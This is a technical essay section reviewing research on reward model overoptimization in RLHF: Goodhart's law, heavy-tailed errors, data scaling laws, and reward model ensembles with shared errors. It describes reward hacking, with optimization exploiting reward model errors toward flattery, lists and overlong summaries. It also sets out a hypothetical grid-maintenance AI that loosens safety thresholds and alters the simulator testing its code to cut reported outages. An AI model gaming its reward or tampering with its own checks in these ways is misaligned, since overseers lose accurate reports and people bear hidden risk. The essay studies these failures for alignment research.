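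If the search in the example continued far beyond 3,000 responses, quality would recover, because the reward model would pick the best of several responses containing the phrase. It wouldn't recover if there were always a rarer and larger error left to find. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a heavy enough tail compared with it, the average quality of the selected responses ends up no higher than without selection. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

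A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a response that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. If training raises the chance to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the language model behaves as before 99.9% of the time, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some language models have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence, but are no better than the original. Training won't necessarily produce these models, and a reward with an upper limit rules them out.

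To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions looked approximately normal, except that the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But both reward models are small and old, and the researchers think that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, as their reassuring theorem requires.

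El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They too found that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this work to errors that depend on quality. If quality and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then selecting responses with scores above a high threshold $m$ gives an average quality of about

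$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m.$$

This falls as $m$ rises only if $a + c$ is negative. The score would then also be negatively correlated with quality among ordinary responses, and pairwise accuracy would be below 50%. Within this model, optimization can't make a reward model harmful if it is better than guessing.

In the other example, quality follows an exponential distribution and the worst responses tend to have the largest errors. Fabricated sources might work this way, since adding more makes an answer worse but also makes it look more authoritative. As the score threshold $m$ rises, average quality falls towards its minimum of zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $b$ now measures how light the tail of the error is. With $b = 3$, a threshold ten times as high cuts average quality to a hundredth. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster, which is the opposite of what happens with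 independent errors. How the errors relate to quality can therefore matter as much as how large they get.

A fall in quality doesn't show that structure is missing. In the example of the phrase worth 20 points, the reward model might have been trained on too few pairs containing the phrase, and a few hundred more might correct its score. Wrong weighting or a lost distinction could cause the same fall.

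### Overoptimization against a known target

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because researchers need many labels at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a gold reward model, a fixed network whose scores count as the truth. They used an InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

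The gold score usually rose at first and then fell. The researchers found that it followed simple curves in $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the size of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25. For best-of-N,

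$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 responses, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. In practice, then, best-of-N often stops long before the damage is serious. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000 as a genuine advance prediction.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on more data also did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Optimizing a larger language model produced smaller gains but about the same amount of overoptimization. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the quality achievable at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn this result may depend on their training settings.

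They attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar responses. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps.

Although these experiments use models from the GPT-3 family and are now mostly of historical interest, they are still useful for testing the argument about missing structure, because the target was itself a network that gave each response one score. Its preferences contained no cycles or disagreements between people, and its labels had no noise. So the failure can't come from too narrow an output, a wrong target, or any feature of human preferences that a single-score network can't represent. Too little data, wrong weighting and lost distinctions could still explain it, especially because most of the proxies were much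 smaller than the gold model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that researchers generally choose a much larger gold model to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any finite network to capture. This is a reasonable way to make the task hard, but a proxy may fail to copy a larger network simply because it is too small or has too little training data. Its failure shows that overoptimization can occur without the complexity of human preferences, although human preferences could still make the problem worse.

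Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning fit the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

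### How much more data helps

If overoptimization comes mainly from a shortage of data, more comparisons should raise the best quality that optimization can reach. Gao and colleagues observed this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the peak gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

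Their gold model is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion weights, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the researchers grouped each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached with any number of candidates.

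The formula comes from a very simple model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and has a probability $p$ of suiting any given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a new prompt. The labels provide no information about any other response, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of these $2pM$ responses.

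Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of them exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

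and the value of $t$ that makes the right side smallest gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$. A similar argument shows that a KL divergence of $K$ limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, further optimization can't raise this limit, and only more data can.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a reward model can come close to the limit. Developers could rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons. For a new prompt, they would use the highest-ranked response that suits it, which amounts to choosing the best of about $p\sqrt{2M}$ responses. Because the logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ is large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the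 result, though they may raise the number of comparisons needed before it applies.

In the experiments, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit much better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but $\log M$ fit almost as well. The table shows some of the results. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit, and a small p-value means the difference between the two fits is unlikely to be due to chance. "Tilting" means reweighting the responses according to the ideal solution of RLHF. The noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

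| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $R^2$ for $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $R^2$ for $\log M$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.39 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.0 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With exact labels, the tests favor $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels, the results don't show which formula fits better. Each fit uses only ten trained models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. But the formulas predict different gains from more data. Relative to the gain from increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the further gain from increasing it to 300 million would be 1.11 times as large under $\log M$ and 0.85 times as large under $\sqrt{\log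 M}$.

The derivation is also less realistic than the good fit suggests. It assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize to new responses. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either. All four prompts that the researchers examined closely had more low scores than a normal distribution would produce. It is probably best to treat the formula as a good description of these experiments and the derivation as a suggestive explanation. The researchers leave human preferences to future work.

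Either formula makes it hard to use persistent failure as evidence that the problem is something other than a shortage of data. In the simple model, preferences have no structure for a reward model to miss, yet performance improves very slowly with data. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons provides only a third of the total gain from 600 to 300,000. A developer who collects ten times as many labels and sees a small improvement might conclude that data isn't the problem, but a shortage of data would produce the same result.

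### What would support missing structure

Better evidence would be an error that shrinks more slowly than the data curve predicts, or stops shrinking, as more comparisons are added. The new comparisons would have to include the kinds of responses that optimization produces. If a reward model overrates summaries full of invented quotations, for example, another 100,000 comparisons of ordinary summaries may not help, because hardly any contain invented quotations.

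Developers can test this by asking people to judge the responses that optimization produced, adding those labels to the training data, retraining the reward model, and optimizing again. If the new reward model scores invented quotations correctly, the old one lacked relevant data. If it still overrates them after several rounds, missing data is probably not the cause, and researchers can use probes to find out whether the network has stopped distinguishing real quotations from invented ones or gives the difference too little weight.

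Gao and colleagues estimate how much several rounds would help. If reinforcement learning covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, their curve predicts an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, $d = 5$ and four rounds, this is about 1.4. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. New rounds also don't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of $\alpha$.

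People also have to do the judging, because a gold reward model can't show how human preferences differ from a network that outputs a single score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people intended.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from human judgments. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained reward models on them, and used PPO to train language models against those reward models. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human summaries. But when the researchers kept optimizing against an earlier reward model, people rated the summaries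 lower, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

So overoptimization also happens when people judge the results. Independent normal noise can't explain a negative correlation. A wrong target is also an unlikely explanation, because the people who disliked the summaries were labelers like those whose choices the reward model was trained on. That leaves an error in predicting those choices. However, the reward model had probably been trained on few summaries like the ones that heavy optimization produced, so a lack of relevant data could explain the result just as well as missing structure. Retraining it on labels for those summaries would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

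Stiennon and colleagues also describe a case in which the target was wrong. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues gave their own labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checked their work. These labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Better supervision seems to have solved most of the problem, without any new theory of what people value. But agreement with a few researchers doesn't show that the labels reflect what most readers want.

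### Could any fixed score be safe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that if a sufficiently capable system pursues an objective that scores outcomes rather than actions, no realistic amount of information about people's preferences would be enough. In one example, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid and gets a reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

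Their theorem compares two ways of being ignorant. An agent that knows nothing about its environment does little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. An agent that knows everything about its environment but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want may do enormous harm. Let $\bar V$ be the expected value to people of the second agent's results, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the two agents' results. To stay above the threshold, the proxy reward $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

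$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\Big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The KL term grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The number $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is small, the objective has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be impossible.

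With a threshold of 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference label supplies at most one bit, so 77,000 pairs would fall far short, but collecting 2.3 million isn't impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be much larger, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

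The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which makes it hard to apply to reward models. Under that assumption, learning that people dislike one blackout wouldn't help predict whether they dislike another, and a reward model trained on some responses would do no better than guessing on new ones. The theorem is therefore about preferences with no structure to learn, so it can't show that reward models have missed the structure in human preferences.

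Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into independent groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The result then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping needn't help, because similar outcomes may be attainable in exactly the same environments. I find this doubtful for broad groups. Some record of a year's electricity supply in which the lights stay on is nearly always attainable, even though any one exact record almost never is. If groups are that broad, $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and the large multiplier disappears.

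The bound covers everything the designers provide that depends on human preferences. For a reward model, that includes the pretraining text, which contains far more information about what people want than the preference labels do.

If the theorem did apply, failure under extreme optimization would be less informative. Every reward model that is feasible to train would eventually fail, whether it had learned people's preferences well or badly. Such failure would still support Soares, who wants a function that survives strong optimization, but it wouldn't count against Barnett, who asks only that a model match ordinary human judgment.

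Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under mild conditions, however little information designers can provide, there is some proxy that an agent can optimize by a limited amount to do better than an uninformed agent. This fits the evidence from language models, where best-of-N sampling with a small N or a short period of training usually improves responses.

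### Must an AI system maximize the score?

The theorem assumes an agent that picks whichever plan has the highest proxy reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that developers shouldn't build such agents. He says a grading procedure that can withstand this kind of search is unnecessary, extremely hard to make, and unnatural. Suppose an AI system cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce. Turner says this system cares about the person's estimate, not about diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans the person would overrate.

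His reply undermines the second premise of the argument from overoptimization, because human judgment would fail the same test. The most convincing of a million liars could probably fool someone who values honesty in her friends. That doesn't mean she lacks a preference for honesty or misunderstands what honesty is. Her judgment is good enough in practice because she doesn't search for the people most likely to fool her.

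A language model trained by RLHF needn't search for such errors either. The scores change its weights during training, but they don't have to become its goal. Training can reinforce only the responses the model writes. If it starts out writing honest summaries and the reward model scores them well, training may strengthen its tendency to be honest, and it may never write the strange text that would have earned a higher score.

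The reply is weaker against the overoptimization that researchers have measured. Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring candidate, whatever the language model was trying to do. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning lowered quality even though the researchers considered their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Training can exploit a reward model's errors without the language model aiming to do so. If a reward model overrates flattery and the language model sometimes flatters, training will make it flatter more.

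Turner's reply is more persuasive when applied to future systems that plan ahead. A planner that wanted to give accurate summaries would have no reason to look for errors in a reward model, whereas one that wanted high scores would. Developers would still need to train the planner to want the right thing. To do that, they would need a reward model that is accurate on the responses that come up during training, though not on every response a search could find.

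## What agreement and disagreement between reward models show

When optimization finds a response that a reward model overrates, the error may be an accident of that model's training. Researchers can check by training several reward models and comparing their scores. If only one of five models gives a high score to a summary full of invented quotations, the error probably comes from something peculiar to that model, such as its random starting weights. An error that all five make probably has a shared cause.

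An ensemble is a group of reward models that score responses together. Ensembles matter to the argument about missing structure because random errors should differ between models and partly cancel in the average, while anything that reward models systematically fail to learn should cause errors in all of them. But errors common to all the models could also come from their training data, pretraining or human judges, which they usually share.

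### Five models from one pretrained network

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes an early test in which a gold reward model stood in for people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The gold model had 7 billion weights, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The researchers trained the proxies in groups of five. Each group started from one pretrained network and used the same 46,000 pairs, so its members differed only in the starting weights of the score head and the order of the data. The researchers repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

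They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. In the example below, the true quality of the three responses is 1, 1.4 and 1.

| Response | Scores from the five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model overrates it | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| No model overrates it | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
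| Every model overrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The average wrongly puts the first response above the second, while the two cautious rules get the order right. No rule helps with the third response.

With best-of-N and up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

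An ensemble of this kind can only remove errors that depend on the random seed, so the gains show that such errors caused much of the damage. But the experiment can't detect common errors that come from the way people judge. The gold model had itself learned from human preferences, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so any human judging habits it picked up count as correct. Reversing labels at random also doesn't imitate a mistake that most people make in the same direction.

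Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, repeated the comparison with four reward models built on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. They also built a single reward model by training several specialized parts and merging their weights. During PPO, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than the ensembles, although its score still fell after peaking. Some of an ensemble's benefit may therefore be available without running several models.

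### Models with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text from a common corpus. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

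On familiar data, the 25 models were about equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared the same pretraining, and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Some of the improvement from best-of-64 selection appears only in the scores of the reward model that picked the summaries. By that model's scores, the average rose from 0.67 to 2.88, a gain of 2.21. The gain was 1.96 when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining. About a quarter of the gain therefore disappears under models with different pretraining, and comparing only models with the same pretraining would have revealed less than half of that drop. The true overestimate could be larger, since models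 with different pretraining may overrate some of the same summaries.

The human choices evidently did not determine how unusual summaries should be scored, and the networks scored them differently. More human choices between such summaries would reduce these differences, so this part of the failure seems to come from a shortage of relevant data.

Before combining scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with the lack of a fixed zero. If one model happens to score every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score is always its own, and the other four have no influence. The researchers therefore added a small penalty to the training loss,

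$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. A plain average wouldn't need this correction, because a constant offset doesn't change which response to a prompt wins.

They then built ensembles of five reward models, either from different pretraining seeds or from one pretrained model with different fine-tuning seeds. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the response each method picked above an ordinary response from the same language model. The ensembles here average their members' scores.

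| Task and model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

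Ensembles with different pretraining seeds gave the best result in every row, and their advantage was greater under strong optimization. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

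The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated, so it might share their errors and miss them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on that data, as a judge. Its judgments confirmed that ensembles beat single models, although the two kinds of ensemble scored too closely to tell apart on the assistant task under best-of-N. They also showed more overoptimization after RLHF than the T5 model's scores did, which suggests that the T5 model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

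### Errors that every member makes

Ensembles didn't prevent several large changes in the language models' writing. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After RLHF with an ensemble of five reward models, about 50% of the language model's answers were lists. Three of the five reward models, each used alone, produced about the same share.

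Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest run of text they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but optimization increased both far beyond anything in the data. News summaries instead became shorter and lost most of their numbers. Leaving out details, such as the age of a man who appeared in court and the dates of his alleged offences, makes a summary less likely to contradict the article.

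Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate similarly when responses are unlike the training data. Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence, because people preferred slightly longer summaries. For a summary with ten extra sentences, the bonuses range from 8 to 12 points. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is only 1.4, so subtracting the standard deviation as a precaution still leaves a bonus of 8.6 points. If readers lose interest after the third sentence, all five models score the summary far too high, and the small differences between their scores give little warning of the error.

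The failures probably don't all have the same cause. The preference data was slightly biased towards length and copying, so the models may have learned those two failures from the data they shared, and training on comparisons of overlong summaries might correct them. The models' preference for lists is harder to explain, because people had preferred lists about as often as they had rejected them. Lists may tend to contain more information, which people did reward, or the pretrained networks may already have favored lists.

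The vague news summaries seem to have resulted from training reward models on the wrong target. The models learned from labels for whether one statement follows from another, and a vague summary can follow from the article. Their scores measured consistency correctly, but readers also want a summary to tell them what happened.

It is also uncertain how bad some of these changes were. Eisenstein and colleagues identified them by inspecting the outputs and used automatic evaluators for scoring, so they did not measure whether users disliked getting half their answers as lists.

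### How many models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give formulas for what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose $J$ reward models give scores on a common scale, and each score equals the response's true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two models' errors. Then the variance of the average error, the expected disagreement and the effective number of models are

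$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho), \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. The effective number is how many models with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. The table gives the results for five models, each with an error variance of 1.

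| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The middle row comes from splitting each model's error into a part that all five share, with variance 0.6, and a part of its own, with variance 0.4. Averaging the five scores leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by five, so the average's error has variance 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68. The shared part moves all the scores equally, so disagreement comes only from the models' separate parts and equals four-fifths of 0.4, or 0.32.

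The two variances in each row add up to 1, so for errors of a given size, the ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate average. Adding models doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging a thousand models reduces error less than averaging two models with independent errors.

Independent errors also make an ensemble safer to optimize against. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overestimate of the best-of-N winner is proportional to the standard deviation of the average error, so going from the middle row to the top row cuts the bound almost in half.

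### Why the scores alone can't reveal a common error

In practice nobody knows $\sigma^2$ or $\rho$, and the models' disagreement doesn't determine them. Five models with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 have an expected disagreement of 0.32, and so do five models with an error variance of 0.4 and no correlation. The variance of the average error is 0.68 in the first ensemble and 0.08 in the second.

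Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer statistic can solve this problem. Write model $j$'s score as $q + b_j + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is a constant for the prompt and $e_j$ is the error. Now choose any function $h$ of the response that averages zero over the responses to the prompt, and let

$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h \quad \text{for every model } j.$$

Each score stays the same because $h$ cancels. The errors still average zero and the differences between models haven't changed, but the quality of the responses and the common error have.

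For example, suppose all five models give response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 1. Those scores could equal the responses' true quality. But A's true quality could also be 1 and B's 3, with every model overrating A by 2 and underrating B by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation based only on the scores gives the same answer.

Researchers therefore need either an outside measure of quality or an assumption that limits the form of the common error. An outside measure might be an exact check of a mathematical answer, or the judgment of people who have time to verify a response. Afrin and Shihab cite a method called CARE that instead makes assumptions about the common error. If those assumptions hold, CARE can separate quality from common errors without correct labels.

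Errors in an outside measure can look like errors that the models in the ensemble share. If the measure rates a response too low by 1, every model appears to overrate it by an extra 1. Suppose four models have independent errors with variance 1, and the outside measure also has noise with variance 1. Each model's apparent error then has variance 2, half of which comes from the measure, so the apparent correlation between models is 0.5. The ensemble therefore appears to be worth 1.6 independent models instead of four.

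Researchers can correct this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They calculate each model's errors once with each measure, then compute the covariance between the two sets of errors, which averages out the measures' noise. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, a single measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two-measure method gave 0.623. It is difficult to find two measures whose errors are really independent.

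### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited an ensemble of five older open reward models, three built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. As an outside measure, they used a Llama-based reward model that was not in the ensemble. Two small language models wrote up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts.

An ensemble of four reward models (two DeBERTa models, the Gemma model and the Mistral model) had an effective size of 1.56 with the first writer and 1.49 with the second. A single DeBERTa model overrated the best-of-32 winner by 1.19 with the first writer and 1.27 with the second, while the ensemble overrated it by 0.80 and 0.69. The ensemble's choices improved less, with the gap in quality between the chosen response and the best one available falling from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first writer and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second.

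Four independent models would show an effective size close to 1.5 if the outside measure were about as noisy as they are, so the audit doesn't establish that the four models share most of their errors. The audit could also have missed shared errors, because subtracting the Llama model's score removes any error it shares with the ensemble. Each result comes from one combination of models, so the larger ensemble may have done better because of which models it added rather than how many.

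A second audit avoided some of these problems by using GSM8K, a set of school math questions whose answers a program can check. It tested all 31 combinations of the five reward models on the same 32 attempts at each question. On the 120 test questions, the average of all five models selected a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the scores was distinguishable from the plain average.

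At least one of the 32 attempts was correct for about 37% of the test problems, so the ensemble missed most of the correct answers it could have found. This is good evidence that averaging doesn't remove some errors, but weak evidence about human preferences. Small general-purpose reward models may just be bad at checking arithmetic, and only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct.

Open-ended prompts would reveal more about preferences, but the outside measures conflict on them. Afrin and Shihab compared the Llama and Mistral reward models as possible measures. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model scored highly tended to get lower scores from the other. On those prompts, the estimated loss from picking the wrong response was 4.0 with one measure and 7.3 with the other. The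 audits included no human ratings to show which measure was closer to what people want.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between reward models might show where a reward model is likely to be wrong, even if agreement proves little. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using ensembles built on a single pretrained language model. They gave each member a new final layer and trained it on a different random half of the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

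Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was first used to choose which comparisons people should label. The selection took the comparison with the most disagreement from each random group of 16, until there were 4,096 labels. If disagreement marked gaps in what the models had learned, training on these labels should have improved accuracy more than training on randomly selected ones, but it did not.

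The researchers then measured the errors directly. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how an imaginary group of judges would split on each pair. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the actual error of their average prediction. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by disagreement gave the same order as ranking them by error.

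The ensembles' overall confidence was nonetheless about right, because the average prediction mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble gives one response a 60% chance of being preferred in each of two pairs. In one pair, people split 60 to 40, so there is nothing more to learn. In the other, 95% of people would choose that response, but the ensemble hasn't learned this. Its members should disagree more about the second pair, but in these experiments they often didn't.

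Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that members with different pretraining disagreed more and made better ensembles, which supports this suspicion. But those members still had failures in common, so sharing a pretrained model can't fully explain the similarity.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) are more positive about uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, they report that predictions with low uncertainty are far more reliable than the rest. Both results can be true, because even a weak correlation between disagreement and error makes low-disagreement predictions more accurate on average. But optimization favors very high scores, and a response that every model overrates will have a high score and little disagreement.

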